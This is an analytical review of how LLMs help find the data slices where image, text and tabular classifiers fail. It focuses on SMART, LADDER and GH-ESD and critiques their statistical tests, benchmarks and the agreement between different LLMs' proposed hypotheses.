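Images with s(X) below a threshold form the candidate slice, because they appear to lack the attribute. The slice counts as an error slice if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the class. For waterbirds, the hypothesis is therefore that the classifier does worse when the picture has no water. Bias-to-Text addresses the same failure by looking for what misclassified images contain, and its keyword for waterbirds is "bamboo".

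### What errors add, and what an average hides

Ghosh and colleagues ran a test with images that resembles the example of the students in London, where no column name pointed to the failure. They added a yellow box and a red box to photos of birds, and in 95% of the training images for one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one. The classifier learned to use the boxes. When the captions described the boxes, LADDER's first hypothesis was their relative position. A description of the task wouldn't suggest this, and neither would a list of the objects in each picture, since both boxes appear in every one.

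LADDER can only retrieve sentences that a person or a captioning model has written. The sentences for the X-rays came from radiology reports on a different set of patients. This works for chest tubes because radiologists everywhere mention them, but they would be less likely to mention a hospital's logo in the corner of an image.

The average also favours common failures. Suppose the misclassified images in a class fall into several groups, each with its own cause. If group j makes up a share wⱼ of the errors and has mean mⱼ, then

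Δ = Σⱼ wⱼ (m_correct − mⱼ)

A failure that causes 5% of the errors has a weight of only 0.05 in Δ, so it will have little effect on which sentences rank highest unless it is very distinctive. After someone fixes the largest failure, a second run might find the next one. A single run is likely to return several descriptions of the same problem. For waterbirds, for example, LADDER found the ocean, boats and lakes.

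An LLM can also look for failures using information stored with an image. Medical images come with records of the patient and the equipment, and Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o these records for a breast cancer classifier. GPT-4o found a 19.5-point difference in accuracy between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and a 10-point difference between images stored in two formats, which differ in whether low pixel values mean black or white. A radiologist viewing the images on a screen would probably not notice the format. However, the prompt contained records only for patients whom the classifier got right. If a setting has the same value in every record, the LLM can't tell from these records whether the setting is related to accuracy.

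*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an LLM agent that proposes features that might raise or lower a classifier's confidence, tests them, and revises its hypotheses based on the scores. It might conclude, for example, that a dog classifier is more confident when the dog is white. Its instructions are to give a final answer only when it is confident, after "proving it in multiple experiments". The agent can follow up surprising results, but nobody sets the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until the results agree with its hypothesis, they will sometimes agree by chance, so its conclusion needs to be checked on images it hasn't used.

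LADDER and Bias-to-Text also need separate test data, because they use the errors to choose the hypotheses. HiBug needs it too, because it searches through combinations of values.

### Text

With text, an LLM can read the errors directly. In an early method, described in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues trained GPT-3 to read samples from two groups of texts and complete a sentence about how the groups differ, for example that one "is military-related". A second model checked each description against a larger sample and ranked the descriptions by how much more often they were true of one group than of the other. If one group contains the texts a classifier got wrong and the other contains those it got right, the descriptions are hypotheses about where the classifier fails.

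GPT-3 could read only a few texts at a time, so it could easily miss a pattern that affects one text in a hundred. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, look for patterns in the whole dataset first. They train a network to break text embeddings into many features, select the features that best predict an outcome, such as whether readers click on a headline, and have an LLM describe each one in words. The outcome could also be whether a classifier made an error. Unlike LADDER's single average, this method keeps different patterns separate. But because it searches many features for predictive ones, it too needs fresh data for the test.

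### Deciding which images fit a hypothesis

Anyone can inspect a rule such as "age is 72 or over", but for images a model has to judge each picture, and its mistakes affect the result.

LADDER's score has a weakness here. Because π is linear, s(X) is a weighted sum of the numbers in Φ(X), plus a constant. The classifier's final layer also computes its score for each label as a weighted sum of those numbers. If the weights for an attribute resemble the weights for the label, images with low attribute scores will tend to be misclassified, whatever they show. For example, one of LADDER's hypotheses for collapsed lungs was about the size and extent of the collapse. X-rays that score low on this are likely to be ones where the classifier has detected little sign of a collapse, so errors on them are to be expected.

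The chest-tube result may show this effect. Ghosh and colleagues report an accuracy of about 98% on patients whose X-rays scored high for chest tubes and 31% on those whose X-rays scored low. In a separate table based on annotations of the tubes, accuracy on patients without tubes is 60.3%. One would expect a gap in this direction if the score also picks out X-rays that are difficult for other reasons, though the two figures may come from different parts of the data. By either figure the classifier depends on chest tubes, but the amount differs greatly.

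GH-ESD avoids this problem by using a separate VLM, Qwen2.5-VL, that looks at the image itself. The prompt gives the VLM the hypothesis and the coordinates of a region, and asks it to answer yes or no. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could produce. GH-ESD takes the logits for "yes" and "no" and converts them to a matching score between 0 and 1:

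c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

c is 0.5 when the two logits are equal and about 0.88 when the "yes" logit is higher by 2. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the VLM to state a number, average precision on part of their benchmark fell from 0.47 to 0.23. Adding "not sure" as a third answer reduced it to 0.18.

They also compared models for this step. SigLIP, which compares embeddings much as CLIP does, took 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, not counting the time to compute the embeddings. On average, 51% of the ten images it ranked highest for a slice belonged in that slice. Qwen2.5-VL took 10 seconds and reached 69%, while GPT-4o took five minutes and reached 71%. Embeddings summarise a whole image, so they are less suited to a question about one bicycle in a crowded street.

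The VLM's matching score depends on both how well a photo fits the description and how clear the photo is. A bicycle lying flat on the ground should score higher than one leaning against a wall, but it may get only a middling score if the photo is blurred. The detector may fail on the blurred photo too, and then some of the errors among photos with middling scores would have nothing to do with the bicycle's position.

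### Testing whether errors rise with the score

Zhang and colleagues test a hypothesis by checking whether errors become more common as the images' match scores rise. If bicycles on the ground are a problem, for example, the detector should make more errors on the clearest examples than on the doubtful ones. They argue against reporting a failure whenever the error rate of the matching images is above a fixed threshold, because error rates vary so much between patterns that the threshold is hard to choose, and because a high error rate might come from bad matches.

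The program discards items with scores of 0.5 or less and sorts the rest. It then moves a window along the sorted list and, within each window, fits a straight line to the errors as a function of the score. The trend for the hypothesis is the steepest upward slope in any window:

Trend(h) = max over windows of slope(window)

The program keeps the hypothesis if the trend exceeds 0.2. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis about "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed. The one about "very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent pattern, and there were too few cars behind trees to reach a conclusion about that hypothesis.

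Taking the maximum makes the test sensitive to failures that appear only at very high scores, but it also makes the test more likely to be passed by chance. Suppose five images have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector makes an error only on the last. The fitted slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. If a detector instead makes errors at random on 10% of images, regardless of the hypothesis, about 16% of five-image windows with evenly spaced scores will have a slope above 0.2. With 50 images, which make ten separate windows, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%. With 100 images, it is about 97%. Overlapping windows would raise these figures.

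Zhang and colleagues suggest windows of at least five images, and larger windows are less erratic. But the threshold is low even for a single line through all the scores from 0.5 to 1. With the same 10% error rate and evenly spread scores, it would take about 290 images to reduce the false alarm rate to 5%. The maximum also doesn't require a consistent trend, although Zhang and colleagues describe the test as checking whether errors rise steadily. Errors could fall over most of the range and the hypothesis would still pass because of one window.

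Zhang and colleagues also tried a version based on rank correlation, which tests whether items with higher scores tend to have more errors, without assuming that the relationship is linear. This version requires a correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05, and it performed about as well as the original. The results were also stable when they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for the number of hypotheses. If the program picks the best of many windows for each hypothesis, the correction must also account for the number of windows.

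A permutation test would do this without assumptions about the windows. The program would shuffle the errors among the images at random, find the steepest slope again, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. A hypothesis would pass only if its real trend was steeper than nearly all of the shuffled ones. The VLM would not have to score any image twice, so the test would add little computation.

The main benchmark for GH-ESD is unlikely to reveal many of these false alarms. Zhang and colleagues built it from the errors of several real detectors, which experts then sorted into known slices. For every object outside those slices, the benchmark replaces the detector's prediction with the correct answer. This removes the scattered errors that could produce a steep slope by chance. A developer who runs GH-ESD on an ordinary dataset will have many such errors.

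## Do the proposed failures turn out to be real?

Researchers mainly check proposed failures by remeasuring the classifier's accuracy on a slice with data that wasn't used to choose the slice, or by deliberately damaging a classifier and counting how many of the planted failures a method finds. Rauba and colleagues did both for SMART. It beat data-only search in nearly every comparison, but some of these tests would have had much the same results whatever the LLM had proposed.

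### The largest gap on prostate cancer data

The main experiment tested classifiers that predict mortality, using a British dataset of 20,000 prostate cancer patients with 12 features each. Each method selected its top slice on training data. Rauba and colleagues then used a separate test set to measure the difference in accuracy between that slice and the other patients. The table gives the average difference over five random splits, in percentage points. XGBoost is a classifier that combines many decision trees. For the "binned" column, Rauba and colleagues divided age, PSA and the number of other illnesses into ten ranges each before running the data-only methods, but ran SMART on the original values.

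| Method | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, binned | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice Finder | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DivExplorer | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Pysubgroup | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Autostrat | 24 | 2 | 9 |
| SliceLine | 26 | 9 | 18 |
| SMART without selection on data | 17 | 17 | 9 |
| SMART | 37 | 37 | 26 |

With logistic regression, SMART's slice has a gap of 37 points, against 26 for the best data-only method. When the LLM guesses the slice without selection on data, the gap falls to 17 points. Three of the data-only methods found larger gaps than that, even though they ignore what the columns mean.

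Rauba and colleagues say the drop from 37 to 17 comes from losing the data-based test. But their reduced version also replaces fitted cut-points, which usually give larger gaps, with the LLM's. A version that used the LLM's cut-points and still selected on data would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

The 17-point figure also depends on which guess the LLM ranks first. In another comparison, the reduced version had a gap of 10 points with GPT-4 and 23 with GPT-3.5. With the full version, GPT-4 did better, with a gap of 40 points against 34 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is the more capable model, so this suggests that LLMs are not very good at ranking their own guesses, and that the ranking has to be based on data.

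The comparison with data-only search has a similar problem. Many data-only methods work only with categories, so their results depend on how columns such as age are prepared. Binning reduced SliceLine's gap by 17 points, more than the 11 points that separate SliceLine from SMART. SMART doesn't need this preparation because it fits its own cut-points. A fairer baseline would also fit cut-points to every column, but without an LLM. With 12 features, it would try 12 slices with one condition and 66 pairs of columns. An LLM that proposes ten hypotheses about 12 columns hardly narrows that search.

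The best evidence that the LLM contributes something is an experiment in which Rauba and colleagues replaced the column names with labels such as "feature_4". The LLM then had to guess what the columns meant, suggesting for instance that the classifier might do worse for one sex if "feature_4" stood for gender. The gaps were smaller than with the real names on both the British data and a set of American prostate cancer records. Since the program still fitted cut-points to the errors, the difference must come from the choice of columns. This shows that an informed choice is better than an arbitrary one, but not that it is better than trying every column.

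SMART's lead also varies with the classifier. On the American records, Rauba and colleagues tested two neural networks designed for tabular data. For TabPFN, SMART's gap was 28 points and SliceLine's was 23, but SMART's results varied widely between runs. For TabNet, both methods had a gap of 17 points.

### How many of ten guesses hold up

The LLM's guesses look much better when judged by how many slices differ significantly in accuracy from the average. On the British test data, an average of 8.5 of the reduced version's ten slices differed significantly at the 0.05 level, and 8.0 still did after a Bonferroni correction. The corresponding figures were 9.5 and 8.9 for the full version, and 3.9 and 2.7 for Slice Finder, the best data-only method.

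Several of the data-only methods could not have scored well, because they don't return ten slices. Autostrat scored exactly 1 in every run on the British data, most likely because it returned a single slice each time. The comparison with Slice Finder is more meaningful, but its top slice had a gap of only one point with a p-value that rounds to zero, so a significant result can mean little. With thousands of patients, even a slight difference in accuracy can be significant, and a classifier will show such differences between many groups that a doctor would think to compare. The paper doesn't report how many of ten randomly chosen slices pass, which one would need to know to judge the figure of 8.5.

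The test also ignores the direction of the difference. If μ_S is the classifier's expected error on a slice and μ_D its expected error on all the data, Rauba and colleagues test

H₀: μ_S = μ_D against H₁: μ_S ≠ μ_D

The paper's definition of a failure requires μ_S to be greater than μ_D, but a slice passes this test equally well if the classifier makes unusually few errors on it. In the sample report, the classifier was more accurate than average on the slice with a Gleason score of 4, and that slice stayed off the list of supported failures only because it had 94 patients. With about 170, it would probably have passed.

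The two-sided test can also count one finding twice. If a classifier does worse than average on one half of the patients, it must do better than average on the other half, and both halves can pass. GPT-4's ten hypotheses for the prostate data included patients with stage 1 cancer and patients with stage 4, and both would count as successes even if the classifier were excellent on stage 1. A one-sided test would avoid this and detect real failures more easily, since at the 0.05 level it requires a difference of 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96.

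The 37-point slice is less open to this objection. The classifier could be 37 points more accurate on this slice than on everyone else only if its accuracy on everyone else was 63% or lower. Unless the classifier was that poor, the slice was a real failure. The smaller differences included in the counts could mean that the classifier did either better or worse on those slices.

Slices with few patients are harder to confirm. When Rauba and colleagues asked for ten slices of 10 to 150 patients each, only about four from the reduced version were the right size, and 2.6 of those were significant. With the full version, 8.2 were the right size and 6.1 were significant. When they asked for ten slices that all involved age, nearly all the LLM's own slices did, but only 5.7 were significant, compared with 9.5 with fitted cut-points. An LLM may correctly identify age as relevant but not the age at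 which the errors start.

Fitting to the data can make results worse when the population changes. Rauba and colleagues also tested slices for a classifier trained on British patients on American ones. With GPT-3.5, the number of significant slices fell from 10 on British patients to 7.9 on American patients for the full version, but rose from 8.2 to 9.3 for the reduced version. With GPT-4, the reduced version was also slightly ahead on American patients, 9.2 to 8.9, although the two tied after the Bonferroni correction. The reduced version was ahead on small British samples too. General medical knowledge seems to be most useful when the available data are scarce or come from a different population.

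### Planted failures

Rauba and colleagues counted missed failures on a simulated dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend, with five columns: gender, race, age, income and education. They chose one, two or three of five subgroups at random and replaced some of the classifier's predictions for them with random ones. The table gives the average share of these altered subgroups that each method missed over 20 runs.

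| Method | One group | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autostrat | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Pysubgroup | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| SliceLine | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| DivExplorer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| SMART | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

SMART missed the fewest in every case, but the test required no insight from the LLM. All five columns are obvious places to look for failures in a classifier that predicts reoffending, and a list with one hypothesis per column would include all five. The experiment therefore measures how well SMART fits and ranks slices once it has the right columns. Testing the LLM's guesses would require planting some failures where an LLM is unlikely to look, as with the students in London whose labels were scrambled.

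In its results for three groups, SMART missed more than a third of the groups, which shows that naming the right column isn't enough. Part of the reason may be that several overlapping weaknesses are harder to detect than a single one. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and someone replaces half of its predictions for half of the population with coin tosses. Its accuracy is then 70% in that group and 90% outside it, a gap of 20 points. If the same thing happens to three overlapping groups, each an independent half of the population, the average gap for each group shrinks to about 11 points, because many people outside any one group belong to another.

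Rauba and colleagues used the same simulation to check whether an LLM's biases would distort the results. They corrupted predictions for either a white or a black minority and recorded which group appeared in the top slice. When they replaced 1% of the predictions, SMART identified the correct group 78% of the time in both cases and the wrong one about 15% of the time. When they replaced 5%, it identified the correct group 98% of the time.

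These figures show no racial bias, but they would probably look the same with a biased LLM. The full version of SMART takes only column names from the LLM, so the LLM cannot favor one group over the other. Bias could still affect which columns the LLM proposes, or which groups it picks when it sets the ranges itself, but this experiment tests neither. The data must also be unusually clean. If the random predictions are coin tosses, replacing 1% of a group's predictions with them lowers its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, which would be very hard to notice in ordinary records.

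### False alarms

Rauba and colleagues tested whether the methods report failures where there are none. They invented a loan dataset with columns such as favourite colour, musical taste and annual rainfall, and decided at random who defaulted. Across 50 runs on each of three versions of the data, SMART never reported a slice. Pysubgroup, DivExplorer and Slice Finder reported 20 every time, the most the experiment allowed, and Autostrat reported one.

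SMART's result probably comes from its feasibility check. If so, SMART never tested a slice, and the experiment doesn't measure how often its statistical step lets false alarms through. The check would have returned an empty list even if rainfall had mattered, as it might for loans to farmers. The data-only results also need some caution, because a method that returns exactly 20 slices in every run is probably listing its highest-ranked candidates, which a user could still test on new data.

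A better experiment would keep plausible columns such as age and income and shuffle the outcomes. The LLM would then propose its usual hypotheses, and only testing them against the data could reveal that they were wrong. If it proposed ten hypotheses and chose the cut-points itself, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce about one false alarm every two runs on average.

In a related experiment, Rauba and colleagues added random columns to five real datasets about loans, breast cancer, diabetes, reoffending and education. As the number of random columns grew, the data-only methods increasingly used them to build slices, while SMART consistently left them out. This is an advantage when a table has many irrelevant columns. However, a condition counted as false only if it used an added column, so a slice that combined original columns by chance didn't count against any method.

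### Matching known failures in images

For images, the usual measure is Precision@10. It requires a dataset whose true failure slices are already known. For each true slice, one takes the ten highest-ranked images in every predicted slice, works out what share belongs to the true slice, and keeps the best result. The final score is the average over all L true slices:

Precision@10 = (1/L) Σᵢ maxⱼ P₁₀(sᵢ, ŝⱼ)

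Here P₁₀(sᵢ, ŝⱼ) is the share of the top ten images in predicted slice ŝⱼ that belong to true slice sᵢ. If nine of the ten best matches for "waterbirds in a forest" are waterbirds on land, the true slice "waterbirds on land" scores at least 0.9.

The formula counts only the best match and doesn't penalise wrong predictions, so longer lists tend to score higher. If a true slice covers 10% of the images and a method produces only random slices, the best of 102 slices would score about 0.39 on average, and the best of 3,666 would score about 0.54.

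Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER had higher Precision@10 than two clustering methods, Domino and FACTS, on six datasets, and improved on them by about 50% on medical images. FACTS first trains a classifier to exaggerate its reliance on misleading features and then clusters the images. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD, report different results for ordinary photos. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, in which the classifier has to recognise blond hair and tends to fail on men. The NICO++ column gives results for the version of the dataset with the strongest link between objects and their surroundings.

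| Method | Uses an LLM | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | No | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | No | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS, a later version of FACTS | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| LADDER | Yes | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| GH-ESD | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, both clustering methods beat LADDER, and ViG-FACTS ties with GH-ESD. Zhang and colleagues took most of the competitors' scores from the original papers, so the scores may come from different classifiers. The published scores for FACTS come from classifiers with exaggerated faults, which should be easier to find than those in the ordinary classifiers that Ghosh and colleagues examined. The two papers may not contradict each other, but together they give no clear reason to prefer an LLM for these two datasets. Waterbirds has only two true slices, so each score is based on 20 images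 per run, and several methods have reached the maximum.

The medical results are more convincing. Domino and FACTS rely on a general similarity between images, whereas LADDER can use sentences from radiology reports that mention details such as chest tubes. LADDER's advantage may come as much from the reports as from the LLM that processes them.

### A harder test for object detectors

Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, which contains real detector errors, is more demanding. It has about 12,000 images of everyday objects, traffic and faces. Three senior researchers described 21 kinds of object detection failure for these images, such as missing a closed umbrella or mistaking a dumpster for a truck, and annotators then spent 1,500 hours finding examples. GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73 on these failures, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for an adapted version of HiBug and 0.28 for an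 adapted version of FACTS.

Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2 themselves, first with a newer GPT model than the original and then with the Gemini model that GH-ESD uses, and it scored 0.63 both times. GH-ESD's lead over HiBug2 therefore doesn't come from a better LLM. The lead over HiBug2 with Gemini is small for the top five images (0.78 to 0.77) and larger for the top 20 (0.66 to 0.52).

GH-ESD's result is more impressive because it found only 102 slices, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags and so had far more chances of a good match. When Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini which slices meant the same as one of the experts' failures, it accepted 74% of GH-ESD's and 36% of HiBug2's. Gemini had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses, so it may have been more likely to accept them because of their wording. The benchmark probably favors GH-ESD as well, because the experts wrote their failures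 as sentences, and a phrase like "a dumpster that looks like a truck" is hard to express in tags.

The hypotheses the LLM wrote from the task description alone scored 0.62, nearly the same as HiBug2's full search. Those based on captions of the images scored only 0.21, but adding them to the others raised the score to 0.73. The 0.62 score is stronger evidence for the LLM's guesses than any of SMART's results, because the LLM wrote those hypotheses without seeing the images or the errors, and the failures came from real detectors.

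A hypothesis can score well on precision@10 even when its description of the failure is wrong. In a second benchmark, for models that trace the outlines of objects, one known failure was that an airplane's outline spread too far when something blocked part of the plane. The best-matching hypothesis was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", which scored 0.9. For detectors that missed people inside cars, "out of focus person" also scored 0.9. These slices contain the right images, but a developer who collected photos of painted airplanes would be fixing the wrong problem.

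### Does knowing the failures help to fix them?

If a slice describes a real weakness, retraining the classifier to target that slice should help. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever known group the classifier gets wrong most often. LADDER retrains a separate copy of the classifier's last layer for each hypothesis, then classifies each image with the copy whose hypothesis best matches it. Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with ordinary training and with five methods designed to improve accuracy on weak groups. The figures are percentages.

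| Task | Ordinary training | Best of the five other methods | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 62.2 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Collapsed lung | 60.3 | 71.3 | 76.2 |
| Breast cancer | 69.8 | 72.3 | 76.4 |
| Abnormal mammograms | 45.6 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

The gains are largest on medical images, and LADDER achieved them without anyone labelling the groups in advance. Part of the improvement may come from using several copies of the last layer instead of one. Ghosh and colleagues therefore applied the same repair to slices from Domino and FACTS, and LADDER's slices still gave better results.

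Zhang and colleagues also compared repairs, although they retrained a single last layer for every method except LADDER. On Waterbirds, the four methods scored between 88.9% and 90.4%, a spread well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, GH-ESD reached 88.2% and LADDER 87.8%, ahead of Domino at 82.7% and FACTS at 60.0%. Domino and FACTS had near-perfect Precision@10 on the CelebA failure, so a high score for ten images does not guarantee that the whole slice is useful for retraining.

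In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained a bicycle detector with more emphasis on bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its average precision rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle photos raised it only to 28.6. But the targeted retraining also used a learning rate five times as high and gave every type of object equal weight at the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from knowing about the hidden bicycles.

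Retraining uses the images in a slice, so it can succeed even if the description is wrong, but people have to act on the description itself. Rauba and colleagues' experiments involved no human participants, so they don't show whether SMART's reports help their readers. Ghosh and colleagues want clinicians to confirm LADDER's findings before anyone uses them to repair the classifier, and they acknowledge that this makes the process more subjective. To test directly whether reports help people, researchers could give some developers a report and others only the average accuracy, then ask both groups to predict which new cases the classifier will get wrong.

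## Do different language models propose the same failures?

When several LLMs propose similar lists of failures for a task, there may be few failures to find, or the LLMs may all be overlooking the same ones. Before choosing between these explanations, it helps to measure how similar the lists are. The usual measure is overlap, the share of hypotheses in one list that also appear in another.

The papers on SMART, LADDER and GH-ESD each report similar results across several LLMs. Only the SMART paper, by Rauba and colleagues, gives figures for how much the LLMs' proposals overlap. The other two describe the lists of proposed failures or report the scores those lists led to.

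### Two lists for the same patients

Rauba and colleagues print the ten hypotheses that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each proposed for the British prostate cancer data. They conclude that many of the hypotheses are similar and that the lists differ mainly in their order and in the reasons given. The table below sorts the hypotheses by the factor they involve. (A prostatectomy is an operation to remove the prostate.)

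| Factor | GPT-4: worse for patients with | GPT-3.5: worse for patients with |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Lower age | Age above 80 |
| Other illnesses | More of them | Several, such as three or four |
| Conservative management | This treatment | This treatment |
| PSA | Lower levels | Levels above 50 |
| Gleason score | Higher scores; lower scores | Scores of 4 or 5 |
| Cancer stage | Stage 4; stage 1 | Stage 4 |
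| Prostatectomy | The operation | No operation |
| Hormone therapy | The therapy | No therapy |
| Radiotherapy | Not mentioned | No radiotherapy |

GPT-3.5's tenth hypothesis combines three factors: patients over 70 with high Gleason scores and stage 4 cancer.

All ten of GPT-4's hypotheses match one of GPT-3.5's if a match only requires the same factor. Only four match if the hypotheses must also name the same group of patients. Those four are about other illnesses, conservative management, high Gleason scores and stage 4 cancer.

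The two LLMs named opposite groups for four of the factors. Both could be right about age and PSA, where a classifier may fail at both ends of the scale, but not about prostatectomy or hormone therapy. The classifier can't do worse than average both on patients who had the treatment and on those who didn't.

GPT-3.5 justified nearly all its choices by the patients' poor outlook, and seems to have confused a poor prognosis with poor predictions. GPT-4 also suggested mild, early cancers, because they have few symptoms and progress slowly. So the two LLMs proposed the same factors while answering partly different questions. This can easily happen with a medical table, where most columns were included because they relate to survival.

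The overlap also depends on the length of the list. Among the first three hypotheses from each LLM, the only shared factor is age, and the LLMs propose opposite age groups. A user who could test only three slices would therefore get different ones from each LLM. Among the first five hypotheses, the lists share four factors and three groups. The remaining five on each list add only one more shared group, stage 4 cancer.

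SMART's scores can't reflect these disagreements. The full version discards the direction of each hypothesis, and the significance test doesn't use it even in the reduced version, so both hypotheses about prostatectomy could count as successes. It is therefore unsurprising that the two LLMs had similar numbers of significant slices on the British test data.

In the reduced version, the accuracy gap for GPT-3.5's top slice was more than twice the gap for GPT-4's, with both logistic regression and XGBoost. With XGBoost, the gaps averaged 12 points for GPT-3.5 and 5 points for GPT-4. The data and the classifiers were the same, so the two LLMs must often have ranked different slices first.

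### How much overlap to expect by chance

The match on factors is also less impressive because there are so few factors. GPT-3.5's hypotheses involve all nine that Rauba and colleagues mention for the prostate cancer data, so any hypothesis GPT-4 wrote about one of them would have had a match.

Models can differ more when their lists are shorter. Rauba and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with four models that were smaller or open-weight (available for anyone to download and run). They asked each model for five hypotheses on the Open University student data and five on the American prostate cancer records, then checked which of GPT-4's factors each of the others had named.

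| GPT-4's factor | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student data** | | | | |
| Disability | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Deprivation band | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Age | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Previous attempts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| "test" column | – | – | – | – |
| **Cancer data** | | | | |
| Age | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| PSA | – | – | – | – |
| Other illnesses | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Conservative management | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
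| Cancer stage | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

The paper mistakenly reports that Llama 3 8B matched 70% of GPT-4's factors on the student data. It matched four of the five, which is 80%, and 70% isn't possible with five factors. The text also summarises the overlap as "60-80%", although Mistral matched only two factors, or 40%, on the cancer data. The average overlap, calculated from the ticks, is 65% on both datasets.

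To judge whether 65% is high, suppose that GPT-4 and another model each pick 5 of n factors at random. The number they share will average 25/n, and the probability that they share exactly s is

P(s) = C(5, s) × C(n − 5, 5 − s) / C(n, 5)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With eight factors, for example, there are 56 possible lists of five, and 16 of them share at least four factors with GPT-4's list. Two such lists always share at least two factors, because there aren't enough to fill both lists with different ones.

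| Factors to choose from | Average overlap by chance | Chance of sharing 3 or more | Chance of sharing 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.5% | 82% | 29% |
| 9 | 56% | 64% | 17% |
| 12 | 42% | 31% | 4.5% |

Rauba and colleagues list eight features for the student data and 12 for the cancer data. With that many to choose from, the models' lists for the student data overlap about as much as random lists would, but their lists for the cancer data overlap much more. Four models picking at random from 12 features would reach the observed 13 matches out of 20 less than 1% of the time.

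However, neither count quite fits the comparison. On the student data, GPT-4's fifth factor is "test", the true/false column probably left over from an earlier run. It isn't one of the eight columns that describe the students, so there were at least nine to choose from. That lowers the average overlap expected by chance to 56% or less. The actual overlap, 65%, is still not far above that.

The comparison on the cancer data treats cancer stage as a single factor, but the table may have a separate column for each of the four stages. In that case, the nine factors mentioned in the paper would fill exactly 12 columns. Random picks from nine factors would produce 13 or more matches about 19% of the time, so the matches would be weak evidence of agreement. The two models with 80% overlap would not stand out much either, since random picks would give each a 17% chance of sharing at least four factors.

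The pattern of ticks is a better sign of agreement. On the cancer data, all four open-weight models named other illnesses and conservative management, and none named PSA. If each model picked five of nine factors at random, all four would make the same choice about a given factor only 13% of the time. Here they did so for three of the five factors compared, which would happen by chance roughly 2% of the time. The result is similar if the models pick from 12 factors. This pattern was found by looking through the table, so it needs checking on other datasets, but it suggests that the open-weight models resemble one another in ways that a comparison with GPT-4 alone doesn't measure.

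Using GPT-4's list as the standard also penalizes models for sensible omissions. None of the open-weight models named the "test" column, which limited their overlap to 80%. Rauba and colleagues conclude that less capable models "still catch fewer model failures", but the comparison can't support this because it doesn't test any of the hypotheses on data.

### Comparing an LLM with itself

LLMs normally choose their words partly at random, so the same LLM can write a different list each time. Any comparison of two LLMs should account for this. If two lists from GPT-4 share only 60% of their factors, a 60% overlap between a GPT-4 list and a Llama list is not evidence that the two models differ.

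Rauba and colleagues don't report repeated runs, but they print two other lists that give some idea of how much GPT-4's proposals vary between runs. Both lists presumably came from GPT-4, which they use unless they state otherwise. The worked example for the student data shares three factors (disability, deprivation and previous attempts) with GPT-4's list in the comparison with open-weight models. That is a 60% overlap, the same as for two of the four open-weight models. The sample report on American prostate cancer patients shares every factor except the Gleason score with GPT-4's list for the same records. This 80% overlap equals the highest among the open-weight models.

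On this evidence, GPT-4's lists resemble each other no more than some other models' lists resemble GPT-4's. Its hypotheses also vary in direction, since its list of ten for the British data includes younger patients, whereas the report on the American data includes those over 75. That difference could be due to the data, and two pairs of lists are far too few to settle the matter.

A proper comparison would run each LLM perhaps 20 times with the same prompt, producing a list of proposed failures each time. Researchers could then compare the average overlap between lists from the same LLM with the average overlap between lists from different LLMs. If the averages were equal, a second LLM would add no more proposals than another run of the first. If lists from different LLMs overlapped less, the difference would measure the gain from using more than one.

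### Four LLMs reading the same sentences

Ghosh and colleagues compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B as proposers for LADDER. They used six image datasets: one each of birds, portraits, cats and dogs, and chest X-rays, and two of mammograms. They show the results in a grid, where a bright cell means that an LLM named that attribute.

They report that each LLM emphasised different attributes but that the hypotheses overlapped considerably. All four LLMs often named the ocean and boats for waterbirds, and bamboo forests and tree branches for landbirds. They also report that the three LLMs in the X-ray comparison all named chest tubes for collapsed lungs. They left Claude out of that comparison to comply with the rules on using the radiology reports. They don't calculate the overlap for any dataset.

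LADDER retrieves its sentences before any LLM is involved, so all the LLMs can work from the same text and don't have to think of these attributes themselves. The printed sentences about landbirds all mention a bamboo forest, and it would be odd for an LLM to read them and not name one. The agreement therefore shows that the LLMs summarise text in similar ways, not that they would suspect the same failures without being shown any evidence. The differences are more surprising than the similarities, because the LLMs chose different attributes from the same sentences.

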